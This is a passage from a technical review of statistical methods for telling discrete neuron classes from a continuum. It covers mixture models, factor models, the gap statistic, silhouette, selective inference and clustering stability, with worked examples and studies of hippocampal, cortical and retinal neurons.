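$$\lambda = 2\{\ell_0(\hat\theta_1) - \ell_0(\hat\theta_0)\}.$$

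The test rejects one component if $\lambda > -2 \ln \alpha$, which is 5.99 at the 5 per cent level. If the null hypothesis is true and $\theta^*$ is the true single component, the likelihood ratio of $\hat\theta_1$ to $\theta^*$ on $D_0$ has an expected value of 1, because $\hat\theta_1$ does not depend on $D_0$. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 20 at most 5 per cent of the time. The ratio of $\hat\theta_1$ to $\hat\theta_0$ is no larger, because $\hat\theta_0$ fits $D_0$ at least as well as $\theta^*$ does. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5 per cent for any sample size.

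The split tests have less power. In simulations with known mixing proportions, where an ordinary likelihood-ratio test is available for comparison, *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* found all the split tests markedly more conservative than the ordinary test, although sharper versions of Markov's inequality recovered some of the lost power.

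### How a mixture tiles a continuum

Both tests have the same null hypothesis, a single normal distribution. Rejecting it doesn't show that the neurons fall into discrete classes, because almost every continuum also departs from a single normal distribution.

For the 1,000 neurons spread evenly along a score from 0 to 1, two normal components, one for each half, fit better than a single normal curve by at least 0.069 nats per neuron, or 69 nats in total. The BIC penalty is only 10.4, so BIC selects at least two components, and about 100 neurons would be enough for it to do so. The split test also rejects the single normal curve, with a gain of about 34 nats on the held-out half when 3 would be enough. Both methods correctly detect that the population isn't normal, but the scores have no gap anywhere, and the components only cover adjacent parts of the range.

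ICL does better here. Splitting a uniform distribution down the middle halves the standard deviation within each group, which lowers the negative log-likelihood by $\ln 2$ nats per neuron. Encoding each neuron's label adds the same amount back, so the penalty on parameters favours one component. ICL can still fail when the distribution is strongly skewed, because it fits a normal curve to each group.

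Other shapes produce other tiles. A heavy-tailed population with one peak gets a narrow component inside a broad one with much the same centre, as if there were ordinary neurons and extreme ones. In a skewed population, one component covers the peak and one or more cover the tail. If the neurons lie along a curve in property space, the mixture places several components along it like beads. More data then allow finer tiles. (Mixtures fitted to the connection weights of trained networks can tile a continuum in the same way.)

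A simulation by van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, shows how often this happens. The simulated values are responses on single trials rather than properties of neurons, but the statistical question is the same, namely whether responses to a stimulus of a given strength vary by degrees or fall into two states. Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 graded datasets from twelve settings and 600 two-state datasets from another twelve, each with 64 items and 168 trials per item, and applied the dip test and BIC at three intermediate stimulus strengths. A dataset counted as having two components under BIC if BIC favoured them by more than 10 at any of the three strengths.

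| | Graded datasets (12,000) | Two-state datasets (600) |
|---|---|---|
| BIC selected two components | 5,577 | 412 |
| Dip test rejected a single mode | 0 | 18 |

All 5,577 errors by BIC came from six settings in which the items differed from one another or the responses were skewed. Each setting had 1,000 datasets, so the error rate across those six was 93 per cent. When items start to respond at different stimulus strengths, some respond at a given strength and others do not, which spreads out the pooled responses. Pooling items with different amounts of noise produces heavy tails. In each case, two normal curves fit the pooled responses better than one.

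The dip test missed nearly all the two-state datasets, probably because the states overlapped too much to produce two modes. Van Rooyen gives this explanation for a companion set of simulated brain recordings, in which the two components lay about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart. An equal mixture has only one mode at that distance.

The brain simulations also show that BIC can select the correct number of components for the wrong reason. It found two components in 44 of 50 two-state sets, but also in 90 of 100 graded sets with no variation in the timing or size of the response. The false alarms in those graded sets came from pooling twenty participants with different noise levels. When van Rooyen divided each participant's values by that participant's spread, these false alarms disappeared, but so did all 44 correct detections. Pooling neurons from layers with different spreads can cause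 the same error. Dividing values by their layer's standard deviation removes this error and, unlike converting them to percentiles, preserves any gap within a layer.

### Factor models as graded rivals

A mixture beats a single normal distribution too easily to be informative, so the comparison needs a better graded model. In a factor model, each neuron has a position on one or more continuous hidden variables, and its properties depend on that position:

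$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{f} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ contains the neuron's factor values, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The matrix $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ specifies how strongly each property depends on each factor, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise, independent between columns, with diagonal covariance $\boldsymbol{\Psi}$. The covariance of the properties is then $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}^\top + \boldsymbol{\Psi}$.

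Now suppose instead that there are $k$ classes and that the properties are independent within each class. Their covariance is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j (\boldsymbol{\mu}_j - \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}})(\boldsymbol{\mu}_j - \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}})^\top + \boldsymbol{\Psi},$$

where $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is the overall mean and $\boldsymbol{\Psi}$ the average covariance within classes. The $k$ deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions. The sum can therefore always be written as $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}^\top$ with $k-1$ factors. This means that $k$ classes and $k-1$ continuous factors can imply exactly the same covariances, and no analysis that uses only correlations, such as a standard principal component analysis, can distinguish them.

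For example, let two equal classes have means of −1 and 1 in each of eight columns, with a noise variance of 1. Any two columns then have a correlation of 0.5. A single normally distributed factor with a weight of 1 in every column gives the same correlation. But the average of the eight columns has two peaks 5.7 standard deviations apart under the class model, and follows a single bell curve under the factor model. Each column on its own has only one peak under either model.

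A researcher can fit both models to some of the neurons and compare their log-likelihoods on the rest. The comparison is nearly fair in this example because the two-class model has 25 parameters and the factor model has 24. But if the true factor is skewed or evenly spread, the mixture may still have the higher log-likelihood, because an ordinary factor model assumes that the factor is normally distributed. The comparison should therefore include a graded model that allows for skewed or evenly spread factors.

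Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 graded datasets and compared how well a graded and a two-state model from an earlier brain study predicted held-out data. The comparison wrongly indicated two states in 989 datasets, including 651 of the 1,000 simulated with the largest differences between the items' thresholds. Van Rooyen then added graded models with varying thresholds, varying noise and skew, and also widened the two-state family. The new comparison made no false detections in the 12,000 graded datasets and correctly classified 599 of 600 two-state ones. This was a favourable test because every graded dataset came from a model in the graded family, so it does not show how the comparison would perform on a continuum that none of those models can represent.

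### Taxometric comparison

Psychologists have had to decide whether a disorder is a category or the far end of a range, and the methods they developed for this, known as taxometrics, examine how properties relate to each other at different points along the range. One of them, MAXCOV, sorts the cases by one property, divides them into slices and computes the covariance of two other properties within each slice. If there are two classes and a slice holds a share $p$ of the upper one, that covariance is

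$$p(1-p)\, d_1 d_2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between the class means in the two properties. It is largest where the classes mix equally and close to zero where a slice contains only one of them.

In the eight-column example, the two models give the same overall correlations but different covariance curves across slices. With two classes, the covariance is 1 in a slice at zero and 0.07 in a slice at 2, whereas with a single factor it is 0.5 in every slice.

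Real curves are noisier, and skew can produce a peak at one end. Ruscio and colleagues therefore simulate two kinds of comparison data, one with classes and one with continuous factors, and make both reproduce the distributions and correlations of the real table. They run the same procedure on all three and measure how far the real curve lies from each simulated one. The comparison curve fit index is

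$$\mathrm{CCFI} = \frac{d_{\text{dim}}}{d_{\text{dim}} + d_{\text{cat}}},$$

where $d_{\text{dim}}$ and $d_{\text{cat}}$ are the root-mean-square distances to the dimensional and categorical curves. Values above 0.5 favour classes and values below it a continuum, while those between about 0.45 and 0.55 count as ambiguous. Because both sets of simulated data have the same skew as the real data, skew alone should not tip the result. The method works best with two groups of reasonable size. Users usually want at least a tenth of the cases in the smaller one, so it would be of little use for 20 neurons among 4,000.

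### Classes and a graded axis in the hippocampus

Harris and colleagues applied both a mixture model and a graded model to the same 3,663 inhibitory cells. Their data were counts of RNA molecules for each gene, so they replaced the normal distribution with the negative binomial, which suits counts with high variance. In the mixture model, they allowed only 150 genes to differ between clusters and selected those genes by maximum likelihood. To escape local maxima, the algorithm repeatedly split every cluster in two, ran EM again and removed clusters that did not improve the fit enough to offset their BIC penalty.

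The count of 49 clusters is partly a result of the sample size. When Harris and colleagues ran the analysis on random subsets of the cells, the number of clusters rose roughly linearly with the number of cells, with no sign of levelling off, and it also rose with the number of molecules read per cell. An earlier study of visual cortex had found 23 clusters in 761 inhibitory cells, and the new algorithm found 30 in the same data. Harris's team concluded that the larger sample and more sensitive algorithm were a more likely explanation for the higher count in the hippocampus than a greater number of cell types. They also say that their model divides graded expression into several clusters.

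To find out which borders were real, they took pairs of clusters and computed for each cell a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\Delta_c = \ln P(\mathbf{x}_c \mid k_1) - \ln P(\mathbf{x}_c \mid k_2),$$

using all the genes. A histogram of $\Delta_c$ with two separate peaks indicates two classes, whereas a single peak indicates that the clusters run into each other. The cells in the histogram must not be the ones used to estimate the two clusters' expression levels. Otherwise, as Harris and colleagues point out, even a random division of one homogeneous cluster would appear to have two peaks, because each half's estimates would fit its own chance fluctuations.

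They summarised each histogram by $d'$, the distance between the two clusters' mean ratios divided by their typical standard deviation. Basket cells and axo-axonic cells, which contact different parts of their target neurons, had a $d'$ of 7.2 and two clear peaks. Ivy cells and one kind of neurogliaform cell had a $d'$ of 1.5 and a single peak. A third pair, with a $d'$ of 3.1, largely overlapped but showed a slight hint of two peaks.

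A $d'$ of 3.1 is weaker evidence than it may look. Cutting an evenly spread score in half gives two halves with a $d'$ of 3.5 on that score, and cutting a normally distributed score in half gives 2.6. Holding out cells when estimating expression levels does not remove this effect, because the border came from a mixture fitted to all the cells. The $d'$ of 7.2 is well above both values and comes with a visible gap.

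The graded model was a single-factor model for counts. The factor correlated with many genes, mostly in the same direction in different cell types. The genes' correlations with the factor in one major group had a rank correlation of 0.58 with those in another. Cells with high values tended to contact the bodies of their target neurons and to express genes linked to fast firing, while cells with low values contacted distant branches or other inhibitory cells. Neither a cell's cluster nor its factor value determined the other, so each model captured something the other left out. Harris and colleagues regard the divisions between the 10 major groups as unambiguous but find continuous variation both between and within classes.

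### Two answers for neurons that respond to value

Researchers studying economic choice have disagreed about whether neurons fall into discrete classes in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where many neurons respond to the value of options. In *Robust mixture modeling reveals category-free selectivity in reward region neuronal ensembles*, Blanchard, Piantadosi and Hayden (2018) fitted a Bayesian mixture to the tuning of neurons from several reward-related regions. In every dataset they found just two clusters, one containing all the neurons that responded to the task variables and the other containing neurons that responded to none of them. Because the responsive neurons formed a single cluster, they concluded that these regions have no robust functional categories.

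Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, came to the opposite conclusion after recording 1,008 neurons in two monkeys that chose between juices. They described each response by its average firing rates in 9 or 10 trial types, subtracted the mean of those rates and scaled the result to length 1, which made each response a point on a sphere. K-means adapted to the sphere then found groups whose members lay much closer to each other than to the nearest other group. The groups matched variables such as the value of one of the juices or the identity of the chosen juice. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the responses between neurons within each trial type, and it was also absent from points spread uniformly over the sphere.

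Some of the disagreement comes from which neurons each study included. Onken and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses differed significantly between trial types, so a cluster of unresponsive neurons could not appear. Their scaling also removed differences in how strongly neurons responded. Blanchard and colleagues kept the unresponsive neurons and found that the main division was between these and the rest. That division could be tiling. If response strength varies by degrees, with many neurons responding weakly and a few strongly, a mixture model will place a narrow component around zero inside a broad one.

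The properties also differed. According to Onken and colleagues, Blanchard's team measured how each neuron responded to the stakes of a gamble and to whether the gamble was informative, meaning that the monkey would learn the outcome soon after choosing. Onken's team suggests that each neuron may instead have represented the value of either the informative gamble or the uninformative one. Two such groups could be separate in the full space of responses but overlap when projected onto the two measured variables.

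They use simulated neurons to show how much the choice of variables matters. The neurons form a round cluster at the pole of a sphere and an evenly filled, banana-shaped band along the equator. An older method assigns neurons to candidate variables and looks for a dip in the distribution of the difference between how well two variables explain each response. With one candidate at the pole and one at each tip of the banana, the dip test detected a significant gap between the tips, because some of the neurons between them lay closer to the pole. With one candidate at the pole and another at one tip of the banana, it detected no dip ($p = 0.313$), although the two groups were separate.

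This is a good objection to testing only along chosen axes, but it does not establish that the orbitofrontal neurons form classes. Shuffling within trial types destroys all correlations between the columns, and a uniform sphere has only those that the scaling imposes. A continuum in which neurons vary smoothly along one or two factors would have strong correlations, so it could also differ from both the shuffled data and the sphere. Onken and colleagues added a nearest-neighbour test, but it has the same weakness because its null model was unstructured random numbers.

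The number of groups was also unsettled. Agreement between the clusters and the candidate variables was highest for two variables, but the group's earlier work had identified four. To decide between classes and a continuum, one would have to fit a factor model to these responses, simulate neurons from it with the same correlations and noise, and check whether k-means finds equally compact groups in the simulated data.

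## Counting clusters and checking that they are stable

K-means divides data into clusters whether the neurons form discrete classes or a continuum, so researchers need ways to choose the number of clusters and to find out whether there is more than one.

### The silhouette

The silhouette compares a neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Let $a_i$ be the mean distance from neuron $i$ to the other members of its cluster. Compute its mean distance to the members of every other cluster too, and let $b_i$ be the smallest of these. The silhouette is

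$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

A neuron's silhouette is close to 1 if it is in a compact, isolated cluster, about 0 if it is on the border between clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. Researchers usually try several values of $k$, the number of clusters, and keep the one with the highest mean silhouette.

With a single cluster there is no $b_i$, so this procedure always chooses at least two clusters, even when the data have none. In the toy mixture with a standard deviation of 0.3, the two classes have a mean silhouette of 0.82. But if neurons lie evenly along a score from 0 to 1, cutting the range into two, three or four equal parts gives mean silhouettes of 0.63, 0.59 and 0.57. The researcher would choose two clusters, and 0.63 is above the value of 0.5 that many users take as a sign of real structure.

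The silhouette also favours ball-shaped clusters, as Turishcheva, Hansel and colleagues (2024) point out in *MNIST-Nd*. Suppose neurons lie along two thin parallel strips, each ten units long and one unit apart. The correct division into strips has a mean silhouette below 0.1, because a neuron is on average almost as far from the other neurons in its own strip as from those in the other strip. Cutting both strips across the middle, where there is no gap, gives about 0.6.

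### The gap statistic

Many researchers plot the spread within clusters against $k$ and look for an elbow, the point after which extra clusters reduce the spread only slightly. For the evenly spread score, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres is proportional to $1/k^2$. Adding a second cluster removes 75 per cent of the original spread and adding a third removes only another 14 per cent, so the plot has a sharp elbow at $k=2$ even though the population has no classes.

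Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the curve with the one that data without clusters would produce. The spread within clusters is

$$W_k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{D_r}{2n_r},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of neurons in cluster $r$ and $D_r$ is the sum of the squared distances between its members, counting each pair in both orders. This equals the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. The researcher then draws $B$ datasets from a reference distribution without clusters, clusters each of them in the same way, and computes

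$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = E^*[\ln W_k] - \ln W_k,$$

where $E^*$ is the average over the reference datasets. A large gap means that the real clusters are tighter than those found in the reference. The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) \ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of $\ln W_k$ over the reference datasets, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+1/B}$ to account for the limited number of simulations. Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic can return $k=1$.

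Software offers other rules for choosing the number of clusters from the same curve. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* gives a made-up curve of eight gap values with standard errors. The rule above selects three clusters, the highest value is at six, and a rule that takes the first value within one standard error of the highest selects five. The same program sums unsquared distances by default, so a user who wants the original statistic has to select squared distances.

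A single cluster count can also miss classes within classes. *The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) tests every $k$ separately by dividing the drop in spread from $k-1$ to $k$ clusters by the drop from $k$ to $k+1$ and subtracting 1. A high value marks a sharp elbow, and its p-value is the share of reference datasets with an elbow at least as sharp at the same $k$. A population with a few families and finer types inside them could therefore have two significant elbows. Like the gap statistic, this test depends on a reference distribution.

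### How the reference changes the result

In a large sample, whether the gap statistic indicates one cluster or more depends only on how much $\ln W$ falls from $k=1$ to $k=2$. It indicates more than one if the fall is clearly larger in the real data than in the reference. The fall is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for an evenly spread reference and 1.01 for a normal one. The table gives the result for six populations with a single property.

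| Population | Fall in $\ln W$ | Even reference | Normal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.01 | 1 cluster | 1 cluster |
| Exponential | 1.04 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Toy mixture, standard deviation 1.2 | 1.09 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Toy mixture, standard deviation 0.7 | 1.34 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Evenly spread | 1.39 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Toy mixture, standard deviation 0.3 | 2.49 | more than 1 | more than 1 |

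(The normal population under a normal reference and the evenly spread one under an even reference are ties, and the allowance of one standard error usually settles them in favour of a single cluster.)

With a normal reference, every population that isn't normal appears to have clusters. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives this as a reason why researchers seldom use a normal null for gene-expression data. With a uniform reference, the gap statistic is strict, and two equal normal components must lie about three standard deviations apart before it reports more than one cluster. A second mode appears at a separation of two standard deviations, while ICL requires 3.5 to report more than one cluster.

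With several properties, the researcher must also choose where the reference points may lie. Tibshirani and colleagues considered spreading them evenly over either a box whose sides are the observed ranges of the properties or a box rotated to line up with the data's principal components. Suppose two properties rise together, so that the neurons lie evenly along a diagonal line. Cutting the line in half lowers $\ln W$ by 1.39, but cutting a square box in half lowers it by only 0.47, so the gap statistic falsely indicates clusters when the box is unrotated. The rotated box shrinks to the line itself, and the gap statistic correctly returns one cluster. *A data-driven approach to estimating the number of clusters in hierarchical clustering* nevertheless uses the unrotated box because it performs better in many cases.

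Turning the box does not help if the continuum is curved. For neurons spread evenly along half a circle, the best split into two groups lowers $\ln W$ by 1.14, compared with 0.92 for the box around the half circle, so the method reports more than one cluster whether or not the box is turned. In several dimensions, no single-peaked reference is strict enough to protect against false clusters in every other single-peaked distribution, a result that *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) attributes to Tibshirani and colleagues. Simulating the particular continuum that seems plausible, such as a fitted factor model or a curve with noise around it, is therefore better than relying on one cautious reference for every continuum.

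### Testing clusters on the data that made them

After finding two clusters, researchers often test whether they differ, but this test can give a highly significant result even when the data contain no classes. For example, k-means with $k=2$ splits 1,000 values from a standard normal distribution near zero, with centres at about $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx \pm 0.8$. The split removes $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent, of the variance. Each half has a standard deviation of 0.60, and a t-test on their difference of 1.6 gives $t \approx 42$ and a p-value below $10^{-200}$. Even 20 values would give a $t$ of about 6.

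The test is circular because dividing the neurons into clusters guarantees that the groups differ, just as a cutoff does. Clustering 500 neurons and testing the other 500 does not solve the problem. When the new neurons are assigned to the nearest cluster centre, the boundary is again near zero and the two groups again differ greatly.

Helgeson and Bair give the general result for normally distributed data. If the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_p$, the best cut into two leaves a share

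$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

of the total variance within the clusters. With one property, that is 36 per cent. With ten uncorrelated properties of equal variance, it is 94 per cent. No fixed share of the variance can therefore indicate a real cluster.

One remedy is to cluster simulated data too and compare the shares. SigClust (2008) simulates from a single normal distribution, so it would report clusters in the evenly spread score, where the share is only 25 per cent. Helgeson and Bair replace the normal distribution with one that keeps more of the data's shape. For each property, they draw values from the smoothed density that Silverman's test uses as its null hypothesis. They then mix the columns to give the simulated table the same covariances as the real one, run the same clustering algorithm and compute the share again. If few simulated tables have a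 share as small as the real table's, they reject the hypothesis of a single mode. But mixing the columns restores only the linear relations between properties, so a curved continuum can still look like clusters.

### Selective inference

Selective inference still tests whether the two cluster means differ, but corrects the p-value for the fact that the algorithm chose the clusters. The corrected p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, given that the true means are equal and the algorithm returns the same clusters. Gao, Bien and Witten developed such a test for hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten developed one for k-means. Both tests assume that each neuron's property vector is a true mean plus normal noise with a known variance $\sigma^2$ in every column.

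The calculation holds everything fixed except the distance $\phi$ between the two cluster means. It imagines sliding the clusters towards each other or apart, runs the algorithm on each altered dataset, and records the set $S$ of distances at which the clusters stay the same. The p-value is then

$$p = P(\phi \ge \phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \phi \in S).$$

A version with one property makes the effect visible. To keep the algebra short, let the algorithm cut at the median, which is where k-means cuts a large normal sample, apart from chance variation. Let $g$ be the gap between the highest value in the lower half and the lowest value in the upper half. If the halves slide together by more than $g$, they overlap, and a cut at the median would produce different halves. So $S$ contains only distances of at least $\phi_{\text{obs}} - g$. Without conditioning, the difference between the means has variance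 $\tau^2 = \sigma^2(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$, and the p-value becomes approximately

$$p \approx e^{-\phi_{\text{obs}}\, g/\tau^2}.$$

For the 1,000 normal values, $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ is 1.6 and $\tau^2$ is 0.004, so $p \approx e^{-400g}$. The average gap in the middle of such a sample is 0.0025, which gives a p-value of 0.37 rather than one below $10^{-200}$. Over many samples these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no difference. The result now depends on whether there is a gap at the cut rather than on the distance between the halves.

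The correction depends heavily on how the researcher estimates $\sigma$. The spread within the two halves is too small an estimate because the cut has reduced it, and using it makes the test reject in about 34 per cent of normal samples at the 5 per cent level. With the standard deviation of all the values, the test rejects in 14 per cent of samples from an evenly spread population and 17 per cent of samples from the toy mixture at 0.7, which has two modes. When only one property is measured, the test therefore hardly distinguishes these two populations.

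Neurons on a continuum differ in their true values. If $\sigma$ represents only the error in measuring each neuron, and that error is small, the test will reject the null hypothesis of equal means because the upper half has a higher true mean. Selective inference removes the circularity, but a significant result shows only that the clusters have different means, not that the region between them is sparse.

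### Measuring agreement between clusterings

Another approach is to repeat the clustering and see whether the same groups come back. *Estimating the number of clusters using cross-validation* (2017) describes the underlying idea as one of stability, in which clusters are meaningful if they turn up again in independent data. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at pairs of neurons and checks whether two clusterings put the same pairs together. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the cluster sizes in the two clusterings, $n_{ij}$ the number of neurons in cluster $i$ of one and cluster $j$ of the other, and $n$ the total. With

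$$A = \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}, \qquad B = \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

the index is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}.$$

The sum over $n_{ij}$ counts the pairs that are together in both clusterings, and $E$ is the number expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. Suppose one run divides 1,000 neurons into the lower 500 and the upper 500, and another run places the boundary 20 neurons higher. The ARI is 0.92, although only 2 per cent of the neurons have changed clusters.

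The researcher can vary several things between runs:

- The random seed of the clustering algorithm, with the table unchanged. This shows whether the algorithm gets stuck in different local optima.
- The neurons in the table, by bootstrapping or by drawing overlapping subsets. The researcher compares the clusterings on the neurons that the subsets share.
- The data behind each property vector, by computing it separately from two halves of the recordings or tokens.
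- The trained model from which the property vectors come.

The ARI needs the same neurons in both clusterings. A biological neuron stays the same when a researcher retrains the model that predicts its responses, but a retrained language model has different neurons, which the researcher must first match. (SAE features raise the same problem, which the section on features discusses.)

If two subsets share no neurons, a researcher can use a classifier to compare their clusterings. *Computational cluster validation for microarray data analysis* describes a procedure called Clest, in which the researcher splits the data in two, clusters one part and trains a classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier then labels the other part, and the researcher compares these labels with a fresh clustering of that part. Clest also requires the agreement to exceed, by a minimum amount, the value expected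 if there were no clusters. Most uses of the ARI lack this comparison with the expected value, although a continuum can produce very high agreement.

### Stable cuts through a continuum

Suppose two researchers each draw 1,000 neurons from the evenly spread population and run k-means with $k=2$. Their cuts vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of only about 0.009. If they apply both cuts to the same neurons, about 1 per cent are assigned to different clusters, and the ARI is about 0.96 on average. With 98,304 neurons each, the ARI would be above 0.99. For a normally distributed property, it is 0.91 with samples of 1,000. More data make the cut more stable, but it still does not mark a boundary between classes.

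The same happens in a long cloud with many properties, because cutting across its long axis reduces the spread more than any other cut. In a round cloud with two properties, cuts in all directions reduce the spread equally, so the direction varies from sample to sample, and the average ARI is about one third. High stability with two clusters therefore shows that the cloud has a long axis, as do both a population with two classes and a continuum in which one factor dominates.

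Changing the clustering method can reveal more than changing the seed. Goggin and Zunder (*ESCHR*, 2024) simulated 1,000 cells that moved gradually between several states and clustered them with a range of methods. Some methods produced roughly the same clusters but placed the borders differently, and none placed a border through a region where the cells clearly belonged to one state. Their own method clusters many random subsets with random settings, including the number of neighbours and the resolution, and gives each cell an uncertainty score. In the simulated data, these scores were high in the transitional regions. They are more informative than a single ARI for the whole population because they can show that one cluster has a clear border while its neighbours merge into each other.

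### Classes that cluster unstably

Low agreement doesn't rule out classes either. When k-means with $k=2$ is run on three equally large, perfectly separated classes, all the same distance apart, it has to merge two of them, and which two varies by chance. Two runs have an ARI of 1 if they merge the same pair and 0.1 if they don't, so the average is 0.4, compared with 0.96 for the evenly spread continuum at the same $k$. With $k=3$, the three classes give an ARI of 1.

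Unequal class sizes and poor starting points also make clustering less reliable. Nellen and colleagues used k-means to cluster cells from a marmoset retina, where types are well established, and found that the result depended on the random seed. One of the four types had only five cells.

Many properties can make clustering unstable without making the groups harder to tell apart. Turishcheva and colleagues trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits into vectors with between 2 and 64 dimensions, and adjusted the training so that the ten digits stayed about equally separable. A supervised classifier recognised the digits with about 90 per cent accuracy at every size. But for k-means and normal mixtures, agreement between seeds and between resampled datasets fell as the number of dimensions grew. Leiden clustering, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and finds densely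 connected groups, stayed stable across seeds but lost some agreement when the data changed. The digits overlapped in these vectors, with fewer than ten clear density peaks, so the experiment tested recognisable kinds without sparse borders rather than classes in the strict sense.

The usual explanation is that distances become more alike as columns are added. If two neurons differ only by independent normal noise in $p$ columns, the squared distance between them has a mean of $2p\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8p}\,\sigma^2$. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is $\sqrt{2/p}$, which is 50 per cent with 8 columns and 5 per cent with 800. With many columns, a difference between classes in only one of them hardly affects the distances. However, a difference of $d$ in every column adds $pd^2$ to the mean squared distance, which grows faster than the standard deviation.

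*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* found almost no harm from high dimensions, partly because its experiments used well-separated normal clusters with centres placed at random in every dimension, so the clusters moved further apart as dimensions were added. The test measured how clearly each of 24 criteria, including the silhouette, singled out the correct number of clusters from neighbouring numbers. For all but one criterion, the result was as clear or clearer with more dimensions. A researcher with hundreds of columns should therefore ask how many of them differ between the suspected classes, because uninformative columns add noise to every distance.

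### Retina and visual cortex

Nellen and colleagues used stability to compare a tissue that has established cell types with one that does not. They trained a network to predict how biological neurons respond to images or films, and used each neuron's weights in the network's last step as its property vector. Their method, DECEMber, adds a term to the training loss that pulls these vectors towards a chosen number of cluster centres. They reasoned that if distinct types exist, this term should make the clusters more consistent between training runs without making the predictions worse.

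In the marmoset retina, DECEMber with four clusters reached an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.96 across three training runs, and its clusters closely matched the known types of 145 labelled cells. In a second retina with two types, k-means and an ordinary mixture model also identified both types perfectly.

For the visual cortex, Nellen's team used 54,569 neurons from seven mice and tried between 5 and 60 clusters. DECEMber roughly doubled the ARI compared with a mixture model fitted after ordinary training, but the ARI did not peak at any number of clusters. A stronger pull made the clusters look well separated on a two-dimensional map, but the predictions became worse and the ARI stopped improving. This suggested to the team that the pull was erasing real differences between neurons. They concluded that these neurons probably form a functional continuum with some local structure.

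The 0.96 would be weak evidence by itself, because cutting an evenly spread score in half gives the same value. The match with the labels is stronger evidence because the labels came from other measurements, the cells' receptive fields and spike timing. The match is not fully independent evidence, since the labelling procedure also used k-means, but anatomical work supports the existence of discrete types in this retina.

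For the cortex, the missing peak is evidence against a set of well-separated types that the model could represent. It is weaker evidence against a few distinct types within a larger continuum, because a single ARI averages over all the neurons. The algorithm also caused part of the instability. When Nellen's team kept the property vectors fixed and changed only the mixture model's seed, the clusterings differed more as the number of clusters grew.

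### A comparison with known overlap

Weis and colleagues simulated populations with a known amount of overlap to learn what ARI curve to expect. Their data came from 32,571 excitatory neurons in mouse visual cortex. An artificial neural network had summarised the shape of each neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive input, in 32 numbers. Earlier studies had sorted such neurons into nine to nineteen types.

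They fitted a mixture with 20 components and generated artificial neurons from it. The artificial components kept the fitted centres and sizes but were all round, with an adjustable variance. For each of several numbers of components, they then fitted 100 mixtures from random starting points and measured the agreement between them with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). With a variance of 0.1 or less, the ARI was at least 0.85 at the correct number of components. With a variance above 0.5, it fell as the number of components rose, with no peak at 20. The real neurons also gave no peak. With 20 components, their ARI was 0.63, compared with 0.62 for artificial neurons with a variance of 0.5.

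A curve without a peak shows that any components overlap too much for this method to recover them, which is the relevant result for a claim about classes. It cannot show that a single process produced the neurons, because the simulated population was built with 20 components.

Weis and colleagues also examined the borders between each cluster and its three nearest neighbours. They projected the neurons in each pair of clusters onto the line between the two centres and computed the dip. One group of large neurons in layer 5, which send signals out of the cortex, was clearly separate from its nearest neighbour. Two clusters in layer 6 also stood out, but neighbouring clusters in layers 2 to 4 blended into each other. The largest dip in the real data lay between the largest dips in artificial data with variances of 0.3 and 0.5.

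This comparison is necessary because cutting a continuum can create a dip. If neurons fill a plane evenly, k-means with many clusters divides it into roughly hexagonal cells. Two neighbouring hexagons meet along one side, which is half as long as the widest part of each hexagon. When the neurons in both hexagons are projected onto the line between the centres, their density at the shared side is therefore half its peak, even though they are evenly spread. This effect would create false gaps, so it can't explain the lack of gaps in layers 2 to 4. The artificial data are a better standard than the dip test's usual p-value for judging the separate cluster in layer 5.

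The overall result did not change when the team used another training objective or replaced the learned numbers with hand-designed measurements of shape. They describe the population as mostly a continuum with a few exceptions, but say that properties other than dendrite shape might still separate the neurons into types.

### The sibling test

Variation within a cluster can come from real differences between neurons or from errors in measuring identical ones. Comparing two halves of the same neuron's data can distinguish the two. In *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2018) recorded 21 cells from a salamander retina while repeating a 20-second flicker 100 times. By the traditional method, 19 of the cells belonged to one type, and the other two each belonged to a separate type.

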